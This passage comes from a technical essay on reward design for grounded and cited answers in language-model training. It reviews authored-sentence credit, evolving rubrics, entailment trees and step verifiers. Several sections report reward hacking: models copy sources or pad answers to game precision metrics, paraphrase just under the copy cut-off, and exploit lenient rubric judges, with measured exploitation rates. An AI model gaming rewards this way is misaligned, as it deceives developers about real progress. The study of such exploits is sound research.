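The version with the best precision produced the answers that GPT-4o ranked lowest. Rewarding detail had filled these answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

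Training on precision alone cut total claims per answer from 45.6 to 40.1 but raised the number of supported claims. The extra 1 in the formula may have contributed to that rise, because an answer with a single, supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with nineteen claims, all supported, scores 0.95.

The 54.4% win rate depends mostly on two of the six benchmarks, LongFact (65.2%) and biographies (59.8%). On the other four, it was between 47% and 53%. Models made all these judgments, with no human raters.

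These models answered from memory and had no sources to copy. If a developer used the same reward for cited answers, a copied claim would count in full towards both precision and detail. The relevance term could still help an answer that draws a conclusion, even one the checker rejects. Suppose every other claim passes, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. Adding the rejected conclusion about the water plant's filters to three supported claims lowers the first term from 3/4 to 3/5. That loss of 0.15 is more than the 0.1 that the judge's preference can add. With ten supported claims, the loss is only about 0.08. If the conclusion makes the judge prefer the answer, it raises the reward when there are at least seven supported claims.

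However, the judge's preference is all or nothing, so if the answer already beats the reference, adding the conclusion only lowers the reward. A judge that favors confident endings could also give the same 0.1 to an answer that wrongly says the water is safe to drink.

### Paying only for the model's own sentences

Authored-sentence credit, the repair that Pham and colleagues propose, removes the payment for copying directly. The credit for a sentence s is the product of three tests:

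credit(s) = (1 if s is not copied) × (1 if s is not vacuous) × φ(p)

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support s. The copy and vacuity tests give 0 when a sentence fails them, so failing either one removes all credit. The support test is graded:

φ(p) = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

With the cut-off κ at 0.5, this equals 1 + log₂ p for any p above 0.5. A sentence with a probability of 0.6 earns 0.26, one with 0.8 earns 0.68 and one with 0.95 earns 0.93. The reward is therefore much smaller when the checker's probability is just above the cut-off than when it is close to 1.

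The method also changes what GRPO compares. Instead of giving every sentence its answer's weight, it takes all the sentences in all the answers sampled for a question and computes

weight(s) = (credit(s) − mean credit) / standard deviation of the credits

The table applies this to the two answers from the earlier GRPO example, with a vacuous sentence added to answer A. The checker's probabilities are invented.

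| Answer | Sentence | Checker's probability | Credit | GRPO weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The water plant replaced its filters in March." (copied) | 0.99 | 0 | +1 | −1.1 |
| A | "The water plant has new filters." (vacuous) | 0.98 | 0 | +1 | −1.1 |
| A | "The February figure was 13 parts per billion." | 0.95 | 0.93 | +1 | +1.0 |
| A | "Lead was lower in April than in February." | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1 | +0.9 |
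| B | "By April, lead was down to 4 parts per billion." | 0.95 | 0.93 | −1 | +1.0 |
| B | "That is a fall of about 69% since February." | 0.80 | 0.68 | −1 | +0.5 |
| B | "The new filters are the likeliest cause." | 0.30 | 0 | −1 | −1.1 |

Training now makes the copied and vacuous sentences less likely and the two supported sentences in answer B more likely. Leaving out the conclusion would no longer help the sentences beside it.

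Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest weight in its group, and that this weight is negative if any sentence in the group receives credit. But a valid conclusion that the checker rejects also gets this lowest weight. In the example, training discourages the conclusion the resident asked for as strongly as it discourages "The water plant has new filters." The correct calculation gets half as much weight as the restated April reading because the checker's confidence in it is lower.

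### How the models changed

Pham and colleagues trained four models this way, with a KL penalty, and tested each on five question sets. The table shows averages over the five sets, before and after training.

| Model | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% to 2.9% | 2.2 to 3.0 | 28% to 22% | 28% to 13% | 4.9% to 0.2% |
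| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% to 5.4% | 2.2 to 3.0 | 30% to 24% | 26% to 13% | 5.3% to 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% to 10.9% | 1.1 to 1.6 | 38% to 25% | 24% to 14% | 4.7% to 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% to 16.1% | 0.9 to 1.6 | 40% to 25% | 20% to 14% | 4.3% to 2.5% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, and supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46%. Both measures used models that were not involved in the training. Answers didn't get shorter on average, and the share of expected short answers on ASQA stayed within a point of its starting level.

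Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the judge model found. For each of 250 ELI5 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they compared one authored sentence from before training with one from after it. The share of these sentences without support fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a relative drop of about 25%. By the judge model's figures, the drop for the same model and question set was 38%.

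Whole answers improved less than individual sentences. Two judge models preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained models' 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, which is roughly even. Answers from support-score training with only a KL penalty did worse, winning about 44% of the time. Human annotators preferred the trained models' answers 22 times and the untrained models' 12 times, with 41 ties. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

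The trained models' answers also contained little new information. On the three question sets with reference answers, their coverage of the reference's key points rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Much of the increase in authored sentences may therefore come from rewording content that the models used to copy.

Much of the gain in reliability came from scoring sentences separately. A simpler reward that did this without the copy and vacuity tests gave a lower average error rate than authored-sentence credit on three of the four models. In direct comparisons, the two judges preferred the answers trained with authored-sentence credit only about 51% of the time. But the models trained with the simpler reward copied more than before. The copy test is therefore most useful to a developer who wants less copied text for its own sake, or wants the model to practice writing from its sources.

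Pham and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B with one part removed or replaced at a time. The error rates below are averages of their figures for the five question sets.

| Version | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
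| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| One weight for the whole answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Pass or fail instead of graded support | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

Without the copy test, copying rose above the untrained model's 28%, while the remaining authored sentences became slightly more reliable. Removing the vacuity test had its clearest effect on ExpertQA, where the error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. The benefit of graded support is less certain, because two training runs of the full method gave ASQA error rates of 3.4% and 4.5%, and they differ by more than the average difference between graded and pass-or-fail support.

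### What the copy test misses

Because a close paraphrase counts as authored, it can earn nearly full credit. A model could exploit this by changing words until just under half the sentence matches. Pham and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it. Sentences just below the cut-off fell from 11.3% to 9.2% of authored sentences, and very close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations.

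But the models' typical authored sentence was as similar to its nearest source sentence after training as before.

In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was asked what Linux is and why it is popular. Before training, it copied a passage's statement that Linux is "very much like UNIX". After training, it wrote that Linux is "very similar to UNIX". The answer improved because it dropped an unsupported claim about a software toolkit, but it drew no conclusion that wasn't already in the passages.

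The method doesn't check whether a sentence is relevant to the question. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B correctly explained which winnings are taxed, then added a sentence about choosing between a cash payout and an annuity. The passage supported that sentence, so it could earn credit even though the user hadn't asked about payouts.

Training also discourages refusals, even when the passages don't contain the answer, because a refusal gets no reward if the checker finds it vacuous or unsupported. The untrained models refused 575 times in one set of comparisons, and a judge model found that the passages lacked the answer in 85% of those cases. The trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. When the judge compared these answers with the refusals on 181 such questions, the answers won only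 32.3% of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

### Criteria that change during training

Copying, padding and refusing are known problems, so a developer can write a test for each, but a model may also find tricks that nobody expected. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with a rubric that another model keeps revising.

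1. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes a set of permanent criteria.
2. At each training step, the agent researches the question and writes eight answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the agent's searches and the existing criteria, then writes new criteria. Positive ones describe a strength or a newly found fact, and negative ones describe a fault.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judges each answer on every criterion, and the same weighted formula as in ResearchRubrics turns its verdicts into a reward.
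5. The system drops any new criterion on which all eight answers score the same. It keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those that separate the answers most.

Shao and colleagues say that negative criteria can catch models copying sources verbatim to raise citation precision, but their worked example is about code. They trained a model repeatedly on one request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. The only starting criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 then wrote negative criteria about irrelevant code, and answers containing it became rarer than in a run with only the starting criterion.

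The same process could plausibly reduce copying, but none of the agent's benchmark scores measures how much it copied. The process would also work only while the answers differ. If all eight copy equally, a criterion against copying can't separate them, and the system drops the criterion. Likewise, no criterion can reward a conclusion until at least one of the eight answers contains it.

One negative criterion in the instructions to GPT-4.1 penalizes answers that treat a correlation as a cause. For the resident's question, a careful judge could use it to reject "The filters caused the fall in lead" while accepting "The filters are the most likely cause."

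### Training with and without a citation reward

Shao and colleagues also paid the agent for good citations:

citation reward = 0.6 × (average F1 over the claims) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a real retrieved passage)

For a cited claim, F1 combines how fully the cited passages support it with whether they are relevant to it. For an uncited claim, the judge decides only whether it needs a citation, and the claim gets full marks if it doesn't. An uncited conclusion about the filters could therefore score 1 or 0 without anyone checking whether it is valid.

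To see whether this reward was necessary, Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650 and continued both branches to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without it.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA, which also scores citations | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
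| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Removing the citation reward did no visible harm, so the rubric probably produced most of the gains at this stage. But both halves had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and citation quality may stay high for a while after the reward is removed. In the main training run, the researchers switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and was slow to compute. Citation quality later fell, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until the run ended at step 4,000.

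Over this reinforcement learning run, citation precision on ScholarQA rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and the depth score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 35.3 to 44.5, so the same training run can improve both citations and depth. Much of that gain doesn't depend on revising the criteria, since a version with only the permanent criteria scored at most two points lower on average.

### Models exploit written criteria too

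A model can still learn to exploit a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to decide which criteria each answer met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

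Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three checking models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

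With the weak judge, most of the model's apparent progress late in training was false. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. A better judge prevents much of the exploitation, but roughly a fifth of the newly credited criteria still did not deserve credit.

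Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic.

The middle group matters most for parroting. Suppose a criterion is "Concludes that the new filters probably reduced the lead." An answer that reports the filter change and then the two lead readings implies this conclusion without stating it. A judge that fills in the missing conclusion would give the answer full marks for restating its sources, although the criterion was meant to reward reasoning.

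Even an accurate judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. When models graded answers against the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge, but when they compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that ask whether an answer mentions something, while its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. All the criteria had positive weights, so the rubric never deducted points for errors or padding. This suggests that rubrics that only reward inclusion are risky, but the experiment doesn't test the negative criteria in DR Tulu.

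Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the three checking models' scores peaked, even though the training reward kept rising. A developer could stop training there. But the measure relies on the same rubric, so it probably can't reveal that an important criterion is missing.

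### New wording and new conclusions

All three repairs can make restating the sources less rewarding, but none of them tests whether a new conclusion is valid. The table shows how each repair would treat five sentences about the water plant, assuming a strict checker that accepts only what the documents entail.

| Sentence | Precision, detail and relevance | Authored-sentence credit | Written criteria |
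|---|---|---|---|
| The lead readings, copied | Full credit | None | Credit if a criterion asks for the readings |
| The lead readings, paraphrased | Full credit | Nearly full | The same as for the copy |
| "Lead levels fell by about 69%." | Full credit if the checker does the division | Graded by the checker's confidence | Credit if a criterion asks for the change |
| "The new filters are the likeliest cause." | None, unless it wins the comparison with the reference | None | Credit if a criterion asks for a cause |
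| "The water is now safe to drink." | None, unless it wins the comparison with the reference | None | None, or a deduction if a criterion warns against it |

Authored-sentence credit scores the paraphrase and the copy very differently, even though they give the resident the same information. It also relies on a checker that rejects both the reasonable conclusion and the unjustified one, so the two get the same score.

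Pham and colleagues didn't design their experiments to encourage such conclusions. Their prompt told the models to use only information stated in the passages, without adding outside facts or explanations, and the judge that measured error rates was also told not to use outside knowledge. A model that concluded that the filters had worked would have broken the prompt's rules, because neither document says that filters remove lead. The results show that training can make a model's own restatements and simple deductions more reliable, but not whether it makes the model reason more.

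Written criteria come closest to rewarding a conclusion, because a criterion can state the specific conclusion an answer should reach. But a person or model has to know the right conclusion before the judge can check for it. DR Tulu's permanent criteria can't easily supply that conclusion, since the model that writes them is allowed to use only the retrieved text as evidence. A later criterion could reward a conclusion that one of the eight answers reached, but GPT-4.1 would first have to recognize it as sound.

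A developer could combine the repairs, using authored-sentence credit for the sentences that report evidence and a separate reward for the conclusion. The conclusion would no longer lose credit just because no source states it. The developer would still need a way to tell a valid conclusion from an invalid one, for example by checking each step that leads to it.

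## Checking the steps from sources to a new conclusion

A checker that compares "The new filters are the likeliest cause" with the two plant documents has to accept or reject the whole inference at once. Checking is easier if the model states its premises, cites a source for each, and shows each step from the premises to the conclusion. The checker can then judge separately whether each source supports its premise and whether each step follows from the premises given for it, without needing a source for the conclusion itself.

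### The water plant, step by step

An answer to the resident could rest on two sourced premises and two assumptions:

- **P1.** The plant replaced its filters in March (Source A).
- **P2.** Lead measured 13 parts per billion in February and 4 in April (Source B).
- **A1.** Filters of this type remove lead (no source).
- **A2.** Nothing else that affects lead changed between the two readings (no source).

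| Conclusion | Stated premises | Do sources support the premises? | Does the step follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead fell by about 69% | P2 | Yes | Yes |
| The filters are the likeliest cause | P1, P2 | Yes | No, because neither premise says that filters remove lead |
| The filters are the likeliest cause | P1, P2, A1, A2 | Only P1 and P2 | Yes |
| The water is now safe to drink | P2 | Yes | No |
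| The water is now safe to drink | P2, "Water with 4 parts per billion of lead is safe" | Only P2 | Yes |

The last row is a loophole because a writer can make any step valid by adding the premise that the conclusion follows. The step check can't detect this problem, so the premise check has to.

A developer therefore needs a rule for premises without a source. Rejecting them all would bring back the strict test, which the causal conclusion fails, but accepting them all would allow the safety claim to pass. A workable compromise is to label them as assumptions, show them to the reader and judge each one separately. A1 is easy to settle because a product certificate for the filters would give it a source. A2 is harder because it rules out an open-ended list of changes, and the most one can honestly claim is that the documents mention none. But a reader who knows that the plant switched wells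 in March can see which premise to reject.

### Entailment trees

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) defined this structure precisely in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. The leaves of an entailment tree are source sentences, the nodes above them are new intermediate conclusions, and the root is the answer. The tree is valid if every node follows from the nodes directly beneath it. A node follows if a person would typically infer it, which is closer to the lenient test of support than to the strict one. Each step should make a single inference, and the tree should include all the knowledge a young child would need.

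The EntailmentBank dataset has 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, which took about 600 paid hours to write. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a general rule, which is A1's role in the water-plant argument.

They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write such trees for known answers. It produced a perfect tree 35.3% of the time when given exactly the sentences it needed, 25.6% with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and 2.9% when a search tool had to find the sentences. The scoring was harsh because it compared each tree with a single reference. In the easiest setting, human raters accepted 58% of a sample of 50 trees, while about 36% passed the automatic scoring.

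Dalvi and colleagues examined faulty steps from a 2021 model. Current models would do much better, but these mistakes are still instructive. In 41% of the faulty steps, the model repeated one of the input sentences as its "conclusion". A check of validity alone would pass these steps, because a sentence always follows from itself. Another 47% relied on knowledge that the step didn't list, though it appeared elsewhere in the input.

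*Entailer* (2022) gives one score for whether each premise is true and another for whether the premises entail the conclusion. However, the truth score comes from the model itself, so it doesn't show that a source supports the premise, as a cited answer requires.

### How well human derivations pass

Even careful people often fail to list everything a step depends on. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) tested 386 human solutions to logic problems. The people who wrote the solutions had named the premises behind each step. A language model, o3-mini, translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver then looked for a situation in which a step's premises were all true but the step was false. If there is none, the premises entail the step.

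Of the 1,305 steps the solver tested, 1,075 followed from the premises cited for them and 230 did not. But 191 of those 230 followed when the solver could use all the premises in the problem. In one case, the first premise said that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician and the second said that he sat in both the Prussian parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both but cited only the second premise, although the conclusion also depends on the first.

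Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 failures by hand and found 21 errors in human reasoning, 11 in translation and 7 in the dataset's formulas.

Anyone scoring cited answers could also use the second check. A step that follows from the full set of sources but not from its cited premises needs a better citation, while a step that follows from neither needs better reasoning. A scorer that treats both failures alike will penalize inference more than restatement, because a restated sentence usually needs one citation and a conclusion that combines sources needs several.

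They also checked that the premises didn't contradict each other, since in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. This matters for retrieved documents, which often disagree. If a third document gave the February reading as 5 instead of 13, a solver without this check could "prove" that the water is safe to drink.

Formal checking is limited by how well steps can be translated into logic. In an audit of 50 steps that had passed, 46 were translated faithfully. Those steps came from logic problems with a fixed vocabulary, but a word like "likeliest" has no simple translation into this kind of logic.

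### Checking each step during generation

A developer can also check steps as the model writes them. In *SAFE* (unrelated to the web-search scorer of the same name), Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to do this for questions that require chaining several facts. Each step states one relation between two things, such as a film and its director. A step is valid only if the passages explicitly support it. When a step fails, the verifier explains the problem and suggests a correction before the model continues.

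Across five models and 3,000 questions, average accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained only about 3 points on 300 questions each.

Some of the improvement may come from the verifier helping to answer the question. Llama-3.1-8B reached 77.9% when given only an explanation of each error and 85.4% when given only the suggested correction. The five models also finished within about two points of each other after starting 14 points apart.

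Requiring explicit support suits questions whose answer is a stated fact at the end of a chain. It would block the causal conclusion about the filters until the system retrieved a document that states they remove lead.

### Correct steps and useful steps

Since a repeated premise passes a validity check, a scorer also needs to know whether a step adds anything. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, score the two qualities separately. Correctness combines the probability that a step's premises entail its conclusion with a check for contradictions against the input and earlier steps. Informativeness measures how much the step helps a language model predict the final answer:

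information gain of step i = log P(answer | steps 1 to i) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

Suppose a model gives the causal conclusion a probability of 0.3 after reading P1 and P2, and 0.6 after reading A1 as well. A1 has a gain of log 2, or 0.69. Repeating the April reading leaves the probability at 0.6, so the repeated step has a gain of 0. The chain gets the score of its weakest step on each measure, so adding a repeated step lowers the chain's informativeness.

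Prasad and colleagues tested this by planting errors in EntailmentBank's reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the informativeness measure scored 0.66 for verbatim repeats, 0.68 for paraphrased repeats and 0.67 for irrelevant sentences. The correctness measure scored 0.89 for invented content. Detection was much weaker on errors that people had marked in a model's solutions to maths problems, where the correctness measure scored 0.28 for invented content and 0.25 for faulty logic.

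Selecting by these scores helped a little. Choosing from 20 sampled solutions per maths problem by both correctness and informativeness gave 20.5% accuracy, compared with 19.6% for correctness alone, 18.7% for informativeness alone and 17.3% for the model's single default answer. The comparison didn't include a majority vote among the 20.

Informativeness has two weaknesses as a reward. It measures progress towards whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so a persuasive step towards "The water is safe" scores well. It also penalizes some good reasoning. Every step had a positive gain in only 72.7% of the human-written chains, compared with 35% to 39% of those with a planted useless step. When gain was measured over three steps at a time, it was always positive in 92.0% of the human-written chains, but also in over 80% of the chains with a useless step.

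### Paying for each reasoning sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, put step checks into training. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), has a checker compare each sentence of the model's reasoning with the evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The reward is

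(1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

FSPO also adjusts GRPO's weights within each answer. An entailed sentence gets a positive weight even in an answer that scored below average, and a contradicted sentence gets a negative weight even in one that scored above average. Neutral sentences keep the answer's weight.

The training data consisted of 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and about 8,000 maths problems, which used an ordinary answer reward. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

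| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 35.7% | 75.5% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| HaluEval-QA, choosing the factual one of two answers | 48.0% | 83.0% |

Much of the maths gain probably comes from the maths training itself. But FSPO also beat two versions of GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, one using only the answer reward and the other using both rewards with unadjusted weights, so adjusting the weights seems to help.

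The reward does repeat the bias towards restatement when it scores individual statements. Suppose one answer restates three facts from the plant documents and then names the filters as the most likely cause, while another restates only the facts. A strict checker labels the conclusion neutral, so the first answer gets 3/4 for support and the second gets 1. If the expected answer names the filters, the first answer also gets 1 for correctness and the second gets 0, for totals of 1.75 and 1. In a group of just these two, GRPO gives the first answer a weight of +1 and the second −1.

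| Answer | Weight of restated facts | Weight of conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Restates and concludes | +1 | +1 |
| Only restates | +1, changed from −1 | – |

The answer reward still favors reaching the right conclusion here, but restatements earn credit in both answers. Once every answer in a group reaches that conclusion, their rewards differ only in the average sentence score. Adding six restated facts to the first answer would raise its reward from 1.75 to 1.90. If a group contained just those two versions, the shorter one would score below average, and training would make its sound conclusion less likely.

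Li and Ng found that FSPO's responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the model didn't pad them heavily. They didn't measure copying or count new inferences, so the effect of this incentive on reasoning is unknown. Restating evidence can also help a model think through a problem, and it does less harm there than when it replaces an answer.

One fix would be to credit a step only if its premises jointly entail it and no single premise does. Unlike authored-sentence credit, this rule would exclude restatements even when they are reworded. But it would also exclude the 69% calculation, which follows from Source B alone, so calculations would need a separate rule.

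### Weighting claims by kind of evidence

Another approach labels each claim by the kind of evidence behind it. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, an architect at Oracle, designed such a score for AI agents that investigate computer failures:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

G, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded and contradicted claims. K is the total for "complementary" claims, which offer another valid perspective without conflicting with the rest. The default ρ is 0.5, so a contradicted claim counts half as much against the score as an ungrounded one. By default, claims matched to a tool's output have a weight of 1.0, and inferences have a weight of 0.6. A report that scores at least 0.80 goes to the user. A report that scores between 0.65 and 0.80 goes back for rewriting, and a lower score triggers a new investigation.

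In a small example, observations about the water plant have a weight of 1 and inferences have a weight of 0.6. Each report has three grounded claims and one ungrounded inference, "The water is safe."

| Grounded claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Three observations | 3.0 / 3.6 = 0.83 |
| Two observations, one inference | 2.6 / 3.2 = 0.81 |
| One observation, two inferences | 2.2 / 2.8 = 0.79 |

The last report has to be rewritten, although its grounded inferences are as sound as its observation. Kamelhar proves that replacing a grounded observation with a grounded inference always lowers the score if any of the report's weight is on ungrounded or contradicted claims. Otherwise, the score is 1 either way.

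The argument for this rule is that inference is riskier than copying. Pham and colleagues' human labelers found more errors in authored sentences than in copied ones, and an automated repair system might act on a mistaken diagnosis. But a correct inference still scores only 0.6, even when it is the only thing the user asked for.

The weights also don't make the score stricter about new inferences. As with a plain support score, a new claim that will count as either grounded or ungrounded raises the expected score only if its chance of being grounded is higher than the current score, whatever its weight. A lower weight even reduces the penalty for a failed inference. The safety claim lowers the first report's score by 0.17 with a weight of 0.6, but would lower it by 0.25 with a weight of 1.

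Kamelhar's worked example shows how leaving out an inference can raise the score. A report on a computer failure contains two grounded observations, a complementary claim, a contradicted claim and the ungrounded diagnosis "This likely reflects a runaway background job." The report scores 0.757, and Kamelhar recommends dropping or softening the contradicted claim and the diagnosis. Dropping the diagnosis alone raises the score to 2.80 / 3.10, or 0.90. The increase is fair if the diagnosis is a bad guess, but if the diagnosis is right, the engineer loses the most useful sentence in the report.

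In one test, a model wrote deliberately overreaching summaries, and another model graded 50 of them for faithfulness. The correlation between those grades and Kamelhar's score was about −0.25, though the sample was too small to rule out zero. Kamelhar attributes the negative correlation partly to statements that something is missing from the passages, which the judge often counted as grounded. Such statements are easy to write and often uninformative.

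Kamelhar suggests using the score to train models or select among answers but hasn't tested either. Before anyone uses it in these ways, it would be safer to report separate scores for observations and inferences, so that a system can't make up for a missing conclusion by adding observations.

### Removing or altering a premise

Even when a derivation is valid, the model may have remembered the answer and written the derivation afterwards. To test this, a developer can change the sources, run the system again and see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

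| Change to the plant documents | What a sound answer would do |
|---|---|
| Remove Source A | Report the fall in lead but not credit the filters |
| Move the filter replacement to May | Say that the filters can't explain the April reading |
| Change the April reading to 12 | Report a fall of about 8% and weaken the causal conclusion |
| Add a notice that the plant switched wells in March | Give two possible causes |
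| Change a detail about the plant's manager | Keep the same conclusion |

The last change is a control. A system whose conclusions shift after irrelevant edits is unstable, not sensitive to evidence.

Kwon and colleagues ran a version of the removal test, though they wanted to see whether the verifier could request missing evidence. They removed one needed passage from each question. Accuracy averaged 44.9% without it and 85.8% after the system searched for more passages. When the models answered correctly without the passage, they may have remembered the missing facts, guessed, or found them in the remaining passages, and the results don't show which.

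Altering a premise reveals more than removing one, because a model can fill in a missing premise from memory but can't have memorized a reading that the developer just made up. The altered premise should be plausible, or the test will reward a model for believing nonsense. The developer should also check only the conclusion, because a model that just restates its sources will report the altered reading too and would otherwise seem to pass.

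A version that takes less work, much like ALCE's test for padded citations, keeps the answer unchanged and uses the checker to test whether each step still follows without one of its premises. This tests only the written argument, which may not match how the model reached its answer, as Prasad and colleagues acknowledge.

### Long chains, uncertain steps and padding

Checking every part of an argument gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts 95% of valid premises and steps, and its errors are independent. A restated sentence needs one check and passes 95% of the time. A conclusion with five premises and two steps needs seven checks, and passes all of them only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). If one failure rejects the whole argument, a scheme meant to protect inference penalizes it again. The same thing happened to the human derivations, where 82.4% of the tested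 steps followed from their stated premises but only 52.3% of the complete derivations met all of Ansari and Liza's criteria. Giving partial credit, or sending only the failed step back for review, would reduce this effect.

Uncertain steps cause the opposite problem. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, a checker that accepts anything over 50% passes them all, but the chance that all four hold is only 41%. The checker therefore has to calculate the probability that all the steps hold and compare it with how confidently the conclusion is worded. Suppose A1 and A2 are independent, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70. The probability that both hold is about 0.67, which is enough to support "the filters are the likeliest cause" but not "the filters caused the fall."

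Writing out the evidence can also make answers worse. Wan and colleagues tried methods that separate a model's reasoning from its citations. The methods raised the study's overall attribution score by 9.6 points on average, but forcing models to ground each claim often lowered their accuracy on complex tasks. A developer should compare accuracy with and without the required derivation to see whether it helps.

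Finally, any reward that counts or averages steps encourages trivial ones, such as "April comes after February." A scorer can delete each step in turn and give it no credit if the conclusion still follows from what remains. It should also give no credit for a derivation that stops short of an answer. Otherwise, a model could earn full marks for a long series of valid steps without establishing for the resident whether the filters worked.

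## Checking a new conclusion when no source states it

Checking each step can show that an argument is valid, but a developer also needs to know whether its conclusion is right. If no source states the conclusion, the developer has to check it another way, such as against a held-back result or a later event, or with a proof checker or an expert. Under most of these tests, a model that only restates the documents about the water plant gets no credit.

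### Withholding a known result

Suppose the plant had kept one line on the old filters in April and published a comparison of the two lines. A developer could remove that comparison from the sources, ask the model to predict the result, and grade its answer against the published one.

Newly finished studies provide many such questions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers register before a trial and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no web access, and the results first appeared after each model's knowledge cut-off. The table shows the mean squared error for 862 effects from 21 papers, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

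| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always no effect | 0.040 |

The baselines matter because many of these effects are small, so a forecaster with no insight also makes small errors. Astra's error was 39% lower than the better baseline's.

A registered plan can contain hints, such as pilot results, and a model could do well by repeating them. Vivalt removed the papers with such hints and got similar results. The training data could also have included the papers' results. No model reported recalling a result from the papers in the sample, though models did recall some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosure. When Vivalt dropped the papers that each model forecast best, up to half the sample, every model still beat the average-effect baseline.

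For each effect, the models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75% to 83% of the time. A model could reach this coverage without estimating the effects, by giving an enormous range for four questions in five and one sure to miss for the fifth. But Vivalt also found that wider ranges went with larger errors, which that method wouldn't produce.

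This test covers only conclusions that somebody later reports as a number. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, and just 1,459 survived matching and screening.

When no study has tested a conclusion, checking it takes a lot of work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) includes a test on 35 unpublished research ideas. Expert researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each idea to find out whether it beat a baseline method. The prediction system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so some 3,600 hours of work produced only suggestive evidence that the system predicts better than chance.

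### When a document gives the conclusion away

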